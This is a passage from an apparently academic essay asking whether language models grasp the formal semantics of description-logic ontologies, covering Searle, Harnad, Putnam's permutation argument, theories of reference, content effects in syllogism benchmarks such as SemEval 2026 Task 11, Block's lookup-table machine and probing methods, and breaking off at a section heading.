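Others suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle replied that the camera's signals would reach him in the room as more symbols. He believes that understanding depends on causal powers of the brain, which a program can't supply whatever its inputs. He makes the same argument about a program that simulates every neuron of a Chinese speaker, so his objection applies to neural networks too.

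The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad was more hopeful. In 1990 he described the symbol grounding problem through the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more symbols. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes his comparison with a book, whose words have meaning for its readers but not for the book itself. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies the problem to statements in first-order logic, the general logic into which most description-logic statements translate. An ontology looks rather like Harnad's dictionary. The four lines about families define a grandparent in terms of parents and children, and a parent in terms of children, but they don't define having a child.

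*Meaning and understanding in large language models* explains Harnad's solution, which is to connect a basic set of symbols to the senses. A creature that can tell things apart and recognise them can attach its first symbols to what it recognises, then combine those symbols to build the rest. For example, someone who could recognise when one person is another's child could then learn "grandparent" from the ontology's definition.

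Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Harnad aimed his argument only at symbolic AI, whereas Searle's also covered neural networks. Harnad's problem therefore applies directly to a symbolic reasoner, but applying it to a language model takes a further argument.

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, however much text it sees. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey, which are about something outside language. The system cannot learn this relation because text contains only the expressions.

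Bender and Koller's main illustration is an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns to predict what one islander will reply to the other, then cuts the cable and replies in that islander's place. It can manage small talk, but when the remaining islander is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what "stick" refers to. Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

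Current language models give sensible advice in such cases. This counts against Bender and Koller's expectation that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, but it doesn't affect Searle's argument, which assumes perfect answers. Many current systems have also been trained on images paired with text, and Bender and Koller accept that such data could teach a system some meaning.

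Bender and Koller's second illustration, which is closer to ontologies, is a language model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub without seeing what any of them does when it runs. They think it would be absurd to expect this model to execute a program. However, they concede that real code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with the correct outputs, and that a learner able to interpret these could conceivably learn what Java programs mean.

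Writing about logic contains something similar. A textbook on description logics may give an interpretation and a statement, then explain whether the statement is true in that interpretation. Unlike a dog, an interpretation such as I can appear in full in the training text. Bender and Koller's argument therefore counts much more strongly against a language model's grasp of reference than against its grasp of truth conditions.

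### Rearranging three objects

Hilary Putnam turned the worry about reference into a mathematical argument. To see how it works, suppose that the world contains only a dog, a cat and a tree, and take this ontology:

1. Dog ⊑ ∃chases.Cat (every dog chases some cat)
2. Cat ⊑ ∃climbs.Tree (every cat climbs some tree)
3. Cat ⊑ ¬Dog (no cat is a dog)
4. Dog(rex) (Rex is a dog)

The interpretation J below is the one its author intends. The interpretation P is J with the dog replaced everywhere by the cat, the cat by the tree and the tree by the dog.

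| Name | Intended interpretation J | Rearranged interpretation P |
|---|---|---|
| rex | the dog | the cat |
| Dog | {the dog} | {the cat} |
| Cat | {the cat} | {the tree} |
| Tree | {the tree} | {the dog} |
| chases | {(the dog, the cat)} | {(the cat, the tree)} |
| climbs | {(the cat, the tree)} | {(the tree, the dog)} |

All four lines are true in P as well. The only member of Dog is now the cat. It stands in the relation "chases" to the tree, which is the only member of Cat, so line 1 holds. The tree stands in "climbs" to the dog, the only member of Tree, so line 2 holds. Cat and Dog still have no member in common, and rex still names a member of Dog. An interpretation may assign any set of pairs to "chases", so it doesn't matter that the cat doesn't really chase the tree.

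The trick works for any ontology. Let π be the rule that replaces each object with another, so that π(the dog) is the cat. No two objects have the same replacement, and every object replaces something. For every expression C, however long, an object x belongs to C in J exactly when π(x) belongs to C in P. This is true of the simple names because we constructed P that way, and it carries over to longer expressions:

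- If x is outside C in J, then π(x) is outside C in P, so the result holds for ¬C.
- If x stands in r to some y in C, then π(x) stands in r to π(y), which is in C in P. The same reasoning works backwards, so the result holds for ∃r.C.

The other constructors behave the same way. Rearranging two sets doesn't change whether one lies inside the other, so every statement has the same truth value in P as in J.

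Adding more statements to an ontology can't fix what "Dog" stands for. We could add that every dog barks, but a reinterpretation can change the extensions of "Dog" and "barks" together, so that the statement stays true. OWL can even describe a small interpretation completely, by naming every object, ruling out any others, and listing which objects belong to which concepts and stand in which roles. Every model of such an ontology has the same structure, but the ontology still doesn't determine which objects make up that structure.

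Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, finds versions of the argument as far back as Gottlob Frege in 1893. Putnam's theorem, in the appendix to *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), is stronger than the example with the dog. It covers what would be true in other possible situations as well as what is actually true, and it applies to any language in which at least one predicate is true of some things but not others.

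Putnam gives new meanings to the words in "A cat is on a mat". In situations where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. Where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words keep their usual meanings. In all other situations, they have meanings that make the sentence false. The sentence is then true in exactly the same situations as before. But in the actual world, where there are cats on mats and cherries on trees, "cat" now refers to cherries. So knowing the situations in which every sentence is true is not enough to know what its words refer to.

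### Suggestive names and unintended models

Computer scientists had criticised their own programs on similar grounds. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, ridiculed colleagues who named parts of a program after what they hoped it would do. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes his advice that a researcher who has called a program's main loop UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034 and "see if he can convince himself or anyone else" that it understands anything.

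The same test works on an ontology. If Dog is renamed G0034 and "chases" is renamed G0035, nothing changes for a reasoner, but a human reader can no longer tell that the ontology is about animals.

The logical symbols do better on this test. Ireson-Paine notes in a summary of the paper that McDermott spent three pages on the abuse of "is a", a label for links in the diagrams that AI researchers used to represent knowledge. Such a link could mean that an individual belongs to a class or that one class is included in another. Description logics separate these two meanings and define each exactly. We could write ⊑ as G0036 and still explain precisely what it means by stating when a sentence containing it is true, but no clause of the semantics explains Dog in this way.

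*Formalizing Ontological Commitments* (Guarino, Carrara and Giaretta, 1994) proposes specifying the intended meaning of a vocabulary by constraining the set of its models. Such constraints can rule out many unintended interpretations. For example, adding the statement that whoever is not a parent is childless to the family ontology rules out K, in which Mary was neither a parent nor childless. But added statements can't rule out rearrangements like P, in which each of them has the same truth value as in J.

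Guarino (1998), in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*, recognised a further limit, which would remain even if we knew that the names referred to the right objects. A model records only which objects stand in a relation, and different relations can hold between the same objects. If the dog barks at the cat and nothing else barks at anything, then "barks at" has the same extension in J as "chases". Guarino concluded that a set of intended models merely "excludes some absurd interpretations" and doesn't really describe what the vocabulary means (quoted in the reading notes *Formal Ontologies and Information Systems*).

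Ontologies often include definitions in ordinary language, such as the Plant Ontology's definition of "calyx". These definitions play no part in automated reasoning, but human readers use them to connect the names with things in the world.

### What HermiT has and what it lacks

HermiT correctly computes entailments for ontologies far too large for a person to work through, yet few people would say that it understands them. Searle would surely agree, since he writes that his adding machine and Schank's computers understand nothing. He thinks that when we say a machine "knows how" to add, we are describing our own purposes in using it.

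One could conclude that correct verdicts are not enough for understanding. If HermiT has complete inferential competence but no understanding, a language model with a perfect score might have none either.

But people who say HermiT doesn't understand may be using "understand" in another sense. "Understanding the semantics" can mean any of three abilities. HermiT has the first, inferential competence, and a good part of the second, a grasp of truth conditions. If we describe the interpretation I completely in OWL and ask which objects have only children who are parents, HermiT will include the childless object c. And when a statement doesn't follow from an ontology, HermiT finds this out by describing a countermodel. It clearly lacks the third ability, a grasp of reference, since it has no way to tell a dog from a tree.

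Missing reference can't be the whole explanation for why people deny that HermiT understands. If an engineer connected HermiT to a camera and an image classifier, so that every dog that walked past became a new instance of Dog, hardly anyone would say that HermiT had begun to understand. People seem to expect understanding to involve something outside the formal semantics, perhaps awareness, purposes of its own, or the ability to use what it knows in a conversation.

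The comparison therefore shows that right verdicts are not enough for understanding in the everyday sense, but it doesn't show that a system with HermiT's abilities fails to grasp the formal semantics. HermiT is the clearest example of a system that follows the semantics, because its designers can prove that its rules give the right answers. Nobody has such a proof for a language model, and right answers can come from very different processes, as in the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up every reply in a table. But even if a language model's answers did reliably follow the semantics, it might not understand in Searle's sense, as is apparently the case with HermiT.

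### Why entailment ignores the intended interpretation

A logician can accept Putnam's theorem and still deny that it reveals a gap in anyone's grasp of formal semantics. Entailment depends on all of an ontology's models, and J and P count equally because both are models of the dog ontology. A reasoner can work out what follows without knowing which of them the author intended.

Thinking about the intended interpretation can lead to mistakes. For example, an English speaker might assume that whatever is not a parent must be childless, but someone who didn't know what the names referred to would have no reason to assume this. Wang and colleagues gave language models hand-written ontologies with concept names like C1 and C2. These names referred to nothing, yet the questions still had definite answers.

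This reply seems to me to refute the argument that, since a language model doesn't know what "Dog" refers to, it doesn't grasp the formal semantics.

It has less force against Searle, who denies that following rules amounts to grasping anything, including the idea of truth in every model. It also leaves out what most ontologies are for. Before a hospital can use a medical ontology and the reasoner HermiT to learn anything about a patient, someone has to recognise that the patient has pneumonia and enter that assertion. Recognising pneumonia takes what Marconi calls referential competence, and a language model that did the job would need it too.

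### People face the same argument

Putnam's theorem applies to statements regardless of who or what produces them. If we wrote down everything people believe about dogs, cats and trees, we could rearrange the objects in the same way, and every sentence would keep its truth value. So if the argument showed that a language model's "dog" doesn't refer to dogs, it would show the same about a person's "dog".

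Putnam didn't accept that conclusion. As Button stresses, he meant the argument to show that it is absurd to picture our words as somehow corresponding to a world wholly independent of our minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* presents the argument as a dilemma for those who hold this picture. Either a theory that passes every conceivable test could still be false, or definite words like "cat" are massively indeterminate. Putnam considers both options absurd.

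Putnam argued that we cannot fix what "dog" refers to by saying that dogs, and not trees, cause people to say it. He called this reply "just more theory", because the word "cause" needs an interpretation too, and we can rearrange its extension along with those of other words. Putnam had earlier relied on causality to anchor language in reality, but *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents it as one more relation among many.

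Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, thinks this confuses fitting the causal connections between words and things with making a sentence about those connections true. The proposal is that the right interpretation must actually fit the connections. Adding "dogs cause uses of the word 'Dog'" to an ontology would indeed achieve nothing, because that line could be reinterpreted too. But the causal connection between dogs and the word is not a line in an ontology, and rearranging extensions cannot change it.

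Lewis prefers a different constraint, proposing that words tend to refer to the more natural classes. Some classes, such as the silver things, reflect real similarities in nature, while others, such as a class containing some coffee, a sparrow and a left shoe, are arbitrary. This constraint doesn't depend on the speaker's experience, so it would help a machine as much as a person. It would rule out many bizarre interpretations, but it is less clear how it would settle whether a word refers to dogs or cats, since both classes are equally natural.

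If Lewis is right that something besides our statements fixes reference, the theorem gives no reason to treat people and language models differently, so critics need to explain what people have that the models lack. Bender and Koller would point to the physical world and to interaction with other people. They note that Dutch-speaking children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it. But the way a child learns a language needn't be the only way for words to get their reference.

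### Inheriting reference from other speakers

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue that a speaker can refer to something without any experience of it. They imagine ants that happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and a logic student, Luke, who sends the same words in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this.

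Luke knows about Peano only from one mistaken sentence. His belief fits Gödel better than Peano, yet when he says "Peano" he still refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen attribute this to the name's history, since Luke picked it up from a community whose use of it leads back to Peano. They also borrow an example from Putnam, who helped develop this account of reference. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if they point at an elm and call it a beech, they have said something false. Their word "beech" refers to beeches because other people have used it that way and because they defer to experts who know the difference.

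A language model's training text also has such a history. The word "Peano" is in it because people wrote about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the argument from symbols alone fails, because these symbols are connected to the world whether or not the model has any access to those connections. In their view, whether the model's words refer depends on whether it belongs to the community whose words it uses. They think its ordinary-looking conversation is evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have proved it.

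The main objection concerns intentions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) appeals to Saul Kripke, a founder of the historical account, who held that a speaker can borrow a word's reference only by intending to use the word as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that ants have no such intention and that Luke does. They leave open whether a language model can have one, but warn against demanding more of it than of small children, who refer to things without any clear idea of a language community. They also cite Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's proposal that language models don't belong to the community, but their words still refer because the models are sensitive to whether their training data is intelligible.

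Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. If he learned to write messages like "Get me out of here!", most people would accept that his words refer to things outside. The case is good evidence that words can refer without sensory contact. It is weaker evidence that language models' words refer, because Izzy is human and we naturally assume that he has intentions.

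Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a speaker can inherit a word's reference without grasping what the word refers to. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, but Luke doesn't know who Peano was and couldn't tell him from Gödel. Names in an ontology also have a history. Whoever wrote Dog in the file got the word from other English speakers, so when HermiT outputs Dog(rex), a chain leads back from that word to dogs. HermiT doesn't take part in conversations, which may be a reason to deny that it refers to anything. But if such a history were enough for reference, its output would refer to dogs even though HermiT has no knowledge of dogs.

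A test of whether a language model knows which things "dog" stands for would have to check whether it can pick them out. Bender and Koller describe one in which a system sees a photograph and has to say how many of the dogs in it are jumping. Language models that accept images can attempt this, and a correct answer would be evidence of an ability that no question about entailment can measure.

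## Whether answers follow the logical form or the meaning of the names

Renaming Dog as G0034 throughout an ontology doesn't change HermiT's answers, and by the definition of entailment it shouldn't. Any model of the original ontology becomes a model of the renamed one if G0034 is given the extension that Dog had, because every statement keeps its truth value. The reverse also holds, so a statement is true in every model of the original exactly when its renamed version is true in every model of the renamed ontology. The same argument applies to any renaming that never merges two names into one.

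If a language model changes its verdict when only the names change, it did not base both verdicts on the semantics alone. The pattern-matching view predicts such changes. In ordinary text, a believable conclusion is probably a fair clue that the argument for it is good, because people mostly argue for conclusions that they and others find credible. A content effect occurs when this clue influences the verdict on whether the conclusion follows. An ontology entails that scarlet things are red only if its own statements guarantee it. Inferentialists may still see nothing wrong with relying on names in conversation, since Brandom treats the step from "scarlet" to "red" as part of the words' meaning.

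Answers that stay the same when the names change are weaker evidence about whether a model understands the logic. The DELTA system still scored 95.3% when symbols replaced the names, but a system that matched forms of argument without understanding what makes them valid would also be unaffected by the replacement.

### Syllogisms as very small ontologies

Most tests for content effects use syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Each of the three statements has one of four forms, and all four translate into description logic:

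| Statement | As a premise | As a conclusion, it follows if adding this leaves no model |
|---|---|---|
| All A are B | A ⊑ B | A(x) and ¬B(x) |
| No A are B | A ⊑ ¬B | A(x) and B(x) |
| Some A are B | A(x) and B(x) | A ⊑ ¬B |
| Some A are not B | A(x) and ¬B(x) | A ⊑ B |

Here x must be an individual name that occurs nowhere else. If we used the same x for "some pets are dogs" and "some pets are cats", x would be both a dog and a cat, and the ontology would wrongly entail that some dogs are cats.

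One of the rules from the DL-Lite study is a syllogism: all C1 are C2, no C3 is C2, so no C1 is C3. The tests in this section therefore cover some of the same logic, but they name things that people have opinions about.

Traditional logic assumes that every class in an argument has members, whereas description logic allows empty concepts, so some traditionally valid syllogisms are invalid in description logic. For example, the argument "all roses are flowers, and no flower is a tree, so some trees are not roses" is valid if there are trees. In description logic it has a countermodel with no trees and a single object, which is both a rose and a flower. Adding the assertion Tree(t), where t is a new name, makes the conclusion follow.

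### Fourteen language models and forty syllogisms

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 14 language models 40 syllogisms in four versions each, using ordinary or nonsense words with the premises in either order. One syllogism states that all calculators are machines and all computers are calculators, and concludes that some machines are not computers. The nonsense version replaces machines, calculators and computers with zimons, blargs and glorps. The conclusion doesn't follow in either version, but it sounds true when the words are ordinary.

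The researchers asked for a one-word answer on whether the conclusion follows, and compared two groups of questions. In the congruent group, the conclusion is either both valid and believable or neither. In the incongruent group, it is valid or believable, but not both. For example, "whales walk" follows from "all mammals walk" and "whales are mammals", but it is not believable. "Cars have engines" is believable, but it does not follow from "everything with an engine needs oil" and "cars need oil".

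Poddar and colleagues define the content effect as accuracy on the congruent group minus accuracy on the incongruent group. Twelve of the 14 language models had a positive effect, and the mean effect was 10.8 percentage points. Four of the most accurate models (GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.6) had effects below 2 points. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest effect, at 46.9 points.

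Much of this difference comes from how the questions were grouped, not from the names. The researchers put nonsense conclusions in the "unbelievable" category, which unbalanced the two groups. Their totals imply that the right answer is "incorrect" for 64 of the 82 congruent questions, but for only 20 of the 78 incongruent ones. A program that always answered "incorrect" would therefore score 78.0% on the congruent questions and 25.6% on the incongruent ones, a "content effect" of 52.4 points.

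We can estimate how much of each effect comes from a general tendency to accept or reject arguments. Let R be the share of valid arguments that a language model accepts and S the share of invalid ones that it rejects. If neither depends on content, the expected effect is 52.4 × (S − R) points. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16.2% of the valid arguments and rejected about 98% of the invalid ones, so its tendency to reject arguments would produce an effect of 42.9 points. That leaves about 4 points for content. The third column below gives this estimate for seven of the models, and the last column gives the share of syllogisms on which the model gave the same verdict in ordinary and nonsense words.

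| Language model | Reported effect (points) | Effect expected from the lean alone (points) | Accuracy (%) | Same verdict with nonsense words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.9 | +0.5 | 99.6 | 99.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | +7.5 | +1.5 | 96.0 | 93.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | +12.5 | +2.4 | 88.9 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | +28.0 | +29.8 | 72.7 | 81.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +31.6 | +23.1 | 69.8 | 81.0 |
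| Gemma 3 27B | −13.7 | −24.6 | 68.4 | 82.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +46.9 | +42.9 | 59.2 | 92.1 |

Across all 14 language models, the lean accounts for roughly 7 of the 10.8 points. It can also hide an effect of belief. Gemma 3 27B appeared to do better when logic and belief conflicted, but only because it accepted most arguments of every kind. After a correction for that habit, believable conclusions helped it by about 11 points. The correction is rough because 80 of the 122 "unbelievable" conclusions are nonsense that nobody could believe or disbelieve, which probably dilutes any real effect.

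The last column is closer to the renaming test. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never changed its verdict, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite changed it on about one syllogism in six. Some of those changes may be random, but the researchers do not report how often a verdict changes when the same question is repeated. Llama 3.2 3B was more consistent than most, at 92.1%, because it rejected nearly everything, so consistency is only meaningful alongside accuracy.

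Poddar and colleagues also scored the same verdicts against believability, although the prompt asked only whether the conclusion follows. The best systems matched the believability labels only about 52% of the time, and the researchers conclude that these systems struggle to judge plausibility. But a system that made no logical errors would match those labels on exactly the 82 congruent questions, or 51% of the total.

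### A competition to remove the content effect

SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, addressed the same problem in Task 11 of its 2026 edition. Competitors had to build systems that judge whether a syllogism is valid, regardless of its plausibility. The organisers supplied 960 English syllogisms for training, split almost equally between valid and plausible, valid and implausible, invalid and plausible, and invalid and implausible. Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, report that the test set for the English subtask had 191 syllogisms. A second subtask added irrelevant premises, a third used 12 languages, and a fourth did both.

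For the English subtask, the score was

accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, report an accuracy of 95.29% and a content effect of 3.21. The divisor is 1 + ln(4.21), or about 2.44, so the score is about 39. With no content effect the divisor would be 1 and the score 95.29.

The organisers' "total content effect" averages two gaps in accuracy. The first is between plausible and implausible arguments of the same validity, and it measures the influence of content. The second is between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility, which instead measures a bias towards answering "valid" or "invalid".

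In one system in Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, a language model translated each argument into logic, and a conventional solver called Z3 decided whether it was valid. The solver does not use the meanings of the names, yet the system had a total content effect of 26.28. It rejected nearly half of the valid arguments but accepted only about 2% of the invalid ones. Plausibility made a difference of only 3.4 points for valid arguments and 0.8 for invalid ones.

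Akinfaderin and Diallo blame the translations, since a mistranslation often makes a valid argument invalid but rarely does the reverse. This can't fully explain their example about roses and trees. Their encoding guarantees members only for classes that are the subject of an "all" or "no" statement, here roses and flowers. It doesn't guarantee that any trees exist, so Z3 would have rejected even a perfect translation.

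The score is also very sensitive to chance. According to the published rankings, one system got 190 of the 191 English questions right, but its single mistake produced a content effect of 1.06 and reduced its score to 57.68. Kartáč and colleagues simulated systems that are equally accurate on all four groups and found that they usually still show some content effect. At 98% accuracy, the effect averages about 2.3, enough to cut the score to less than half the maximum. Only four entries to the English subtask had an effect larger than chance would readily explain.

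A model can also score well without being good at logic. Abi Akl and colleagues trained one small language model to judge syllogisms in English and another to judge them in logical notation. The English model had an accuracy of 93.19% and an effect of 9.57, while the notation model had an accuracy of 66.49% and an effect of 3.50. Their scores were almost equal, at 27.74 and 26.54.

### Perfect scores and a table of answers

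Several systems nonetheless scored 100% with no content effect. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) did so on three of the four subtasks in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*. They generated training examples from every possible form of syllogism, using real nouns, gibberish and abstract symbols, and penalised the system when its confidence varied with plausibility. On the English subtask, training on the generated examples was enough without the penalty.

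They reached 89.06% on the fourth subtask. According to their results table, this figure comes from the English system working from ChatGPT's translation of the questions. The systems that read the original languages reached 84% to 88%.

A syllogism, which has two premises and a conclusion, can take 256 forms. Each of the three statements can be one of four types, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. The term that the premises share can be the subject or the predicate of each premise, so each combination has four arrangements. Only 24 of the 256 forms are valid if every class has members. Description logic allows empty classes, so it rules out the nine that draw a "some" conclusion from two premises with "all" or "no", which leaves 15.

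A table that lists the 24 valid forms can therefore answer any question about a syllogism once its form is known. In *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each argument with letters for the names, as in "All B are A. All C are A. All C are B", and a short program looked up the result in such a table. On the English and multilingual subtasks without irrelevant premises, the system scored 100% with no content effect. *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) also used a table of the 24 forms and got a perfect score in English.

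The table classifies every syllogism correctly as valid or invalid, but it doesn't include truth conditions. It can't determine whether "all A are B" is true in a given interpretation or produce a countermodel for any of the 232 forms it marks invalid. A model could therefore get a perfect score by memorising the valid forms. Such a score does rule out a strong influence of the names, at least on questions like these.

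The language model does the harder part, which is finding the form. It has to recognise, for example, that "there are no birds that are not flightless" means that all birds are flightless, which takes some command of "no" and "not". Gemini 3 Flash also did well without the table, with 98.43% accuracy.

For smaller language models, translating the arguments into logical notation was not enough. Kartáč and colleagues tested a model with 4 billion parameters on 500 training examples. When it judged the English arguments directly, its accuracy was 84.2% and its content effect was 14.7. When it judged its own translations into logic, accuracy fell to 79.2% and the effect rose to 20.2. The formulas still contained names such as "computer", so translation had not removed the content. When a theorem prover judged the translations instead, accuracy rose to 95.8% and the effect fell to 2.3.

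A perfect score also requires matching the organisers' labels, some of which are doubtful. Kartáč and colleagues found ten plainly wrong labels among the first 500 training examples. One was "invalid" for the valid argument that all animals are flightless and every bird is an animal, so no bird is not flightless.

Other labels are correct only on a narrow definition of a syllogism. Muhamad and colleagues describe a test question labelled "invalid" whose premises are that no bikes are cars and every bike is a vehicle, and whose conclusion is that some vehicles are bikes. Gemini 3 Flash called the argument valid, which the researchers attribute to the plausible conclusion. But the organisers confirmed to Kartáč and colleagues that the task assumes classes have members. If bikes exist, the second premise implies that some vehicles are bikes, so Gemini was right that the conclusion follows.

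Kartáč and colleagues, who encountered the same pattern with birds and animals, explain that the argument breaks a traditional rule about where the terms may appear. The label is correct in description logic, which allows for there being no bikes. But the argument about roses and trees should then be invalid too, and the training data labels it as valid, so no single definition of entailment gives both labels.

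### Arguments that don't fit in the table

A table can't list every logical form once arguments can have any number of premises. Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2026), in *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, tested such arguments using collections of about 40 statements in made-up words. They fine-tuned the language models FLAN-T5-base and GPT-4o-mini to pick out exactly the statements needed to prove a given conclusion.

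When FLAN-T5 and GPT-4o-mini were trained on chains of every length, both got at least 98% right on the shortest ones. With the short chains left out of training, accuracy on them fell to 84% for FLAN-T5 and 76% for GPT-4o-mini, although they require less reasoning than the chains in training. The worst case was arguments of the form "all A are B, all C are D, and some A are not D, so some B are not C." On short versions of these, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 91% to 20%.

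The names were meaningless, so they can't explain this failure. Some errors were mild, because the systems lost credit for including a statement the proof didn't need. Accepting those answers would raise GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy on short chains by about 9 points. The other errors are hard to explain if the systems were working out what follows from the premises. They show that a system can ignore the names completely and still depend on patterns in its training examples.

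### The same effect in people

People show content effects too. Poddar and colleagues cite 1983 work by the psychologists Evans, Barston and Pollard, who found that a conclusion's believability influences how people judge syllogisms. People tend to accept invalid arguments for plausible conclusions and reject valid arguments for implausible ones.

Comparing a human percentage with the figures for language models does not show which does better, because the size of the effect depends on the mix of questions and on how readily someone says yes, as the program that always answers "incorrect" demonstrates. Psychologists have run into the same difficulty. Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that the effect in people is a response bias, in which a believable conclusion makes people readier to say yes without making them reason any worse.

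These experiments are no reason to think that people don't know what "all" means. Someone who infers that cars have engines from the fact that they need oil will usually see the mistake when reminded that door hinges need oil too. Hinges are a counterexample to the argument's form, and recognising this takes a grasp of truth conditions, which a one-word verdict doesn't test. A language model that shows a content effect may also have this grasp. The effect shows that something else influenced the verdict, and it would take further questions to find out whether the model can correct itself.

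The absence of a content effect doesn't show understanding either. HermiT and the table of 24 forms have no such effect because neither uses the meanings of the names. A system can be misled by "whales walk" only if it connects "whale" with other things it has learned about whales, and on the inferentialist view, those connections are part of knowing the word. So a content effect counts against the claim that a system's verdicts follow the formal semantics, but it also suggests that the system has learned something about what the names mean.

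Even a small effect matters to anyone who uses a language model to check an ontology, because mistakes in an ontology often show up as absurd conclusions that follow from it. An engineer who wrote the faulty definition of Father needs to know that it makes all males fathers, and a model that rejects valid arguments because their conclusions are unbelievable would fail to report this.

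## Whether the evidence has to come from inside the language model

A table of the 24 valid syllogisms is enough to judge any syllogism correctly, yet nobody would say the table understands logic. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a more extreme case, a machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would but has no intelligence. He concluded that whether something is intelligent depends partly on what happens inside it.

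Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, explains how programmers could fill such a machine. They list everything a judge could type at the start of an hour-long conversation. The list is finite because people type at a limited speed on a limited number of keys. For each entry, the programmers write one sensible reply, perhaps the one Block's Aunt Bubbles would give. They then do the same for everything the judge could type next, and so on until the hour is used up. During the test, the machine finds the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. Block says it has "the intelligence of a jukebox", even though it does as well in the test as Aunt Bubbles would.

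*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process.

### How large a table can be

Block grants that his machine is too big to exist. An imaginary counterexample can still refute a definition, and he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the ability to pass a conversation test. But anyone studying a real language model can reply that the model must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

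Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes how critics of Searle's Chinese room developed this reply. The lookup table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. The critics argued that we would have to suppose a compact program represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason to explain how it could do equally well. Aaronson finds the argument extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it.

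For small logics the reply fails, because the table is easy to build. Suppose an ontology can use three concept names, no roles, and only statements of the forms "all A are B" and "no A are B". There are 12 possible statements, including "no A are A" (which makes A empty), if we leave out trivial ones and count "no A are B" and "no B are A" as one. That gives 2¹², or 4,096, possible ontologies. A table with the right verdict on each of the 12 statements for every ontology has 49,152 entries, which any phone could store.

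Even ten concept names allow 145 possible statements and about 4 × 10⁴³ ontologies, far too many to store. So a language model that answers well on randomly chosen ontologies of this size cannot be looking up its answers in a complete table.

Behavioral tests don't rule out every alternative to understanding, since a short program that applies inference rules could answer all the same questions without considering any object or set. A compact system can also be wrong. BERT was compact, but changing the questions showed that it relied partly on the number of rules. The other way to find out what a system is doing is to look inside it.

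### Reading a network's activity, and changing it

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that later layers work with. Probing tests whether these numbers contain a particular piece of information, such as whether an argument is valid:

1. Collect many arguments labelled valid or invalid.
2. Run the language model on them and record the activations at one layer.
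3. Train a simple classifier on the recordings. It usually computes a weighted sum of the numbers and answers "valid" if the sum is above a threshold.
4. Test the classifier on new arguments.

The classifier has to be simple, because a powerful one might work out the answer itself.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but the rest of the network may not use it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies this as a general problem for probing. Similarly, a teacher may be able to tell from an exam paper that the student is left-handed, even though this didn't affect the answers.

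The information a probe finds may also be available from individual words, without their context. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reruns published probing analyses with static word embeddings, which assign each word the same numbers whatever the context. If a probe does equally well on these, its success is not evidence that the language model computed anything from the text. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probing can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Their title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard methods found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

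Causal intervention changes the activity and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. One common version, activation patching, works like this for the unfinished argument "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are":

1. Run the language model and record how strongly it prefers C to B as the next word.
2. Replace the second B with D, which breaks the link between the premises, and record the preference again.
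3. Run the broken argument once more, but give one component the activation it had in the original run.
4. Measure how much of the preference for C returns.

If the answer returns, it depends on something in that activation. Changing information that the network ignores would not change the answer, so this result is evidence of use, which a probe cannot provide. It still doesn't prove that the researchers have described the information correctly. Méloux and colleagues' warning also covers causal analyses, and they recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives.

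### A circuit for syllogisms

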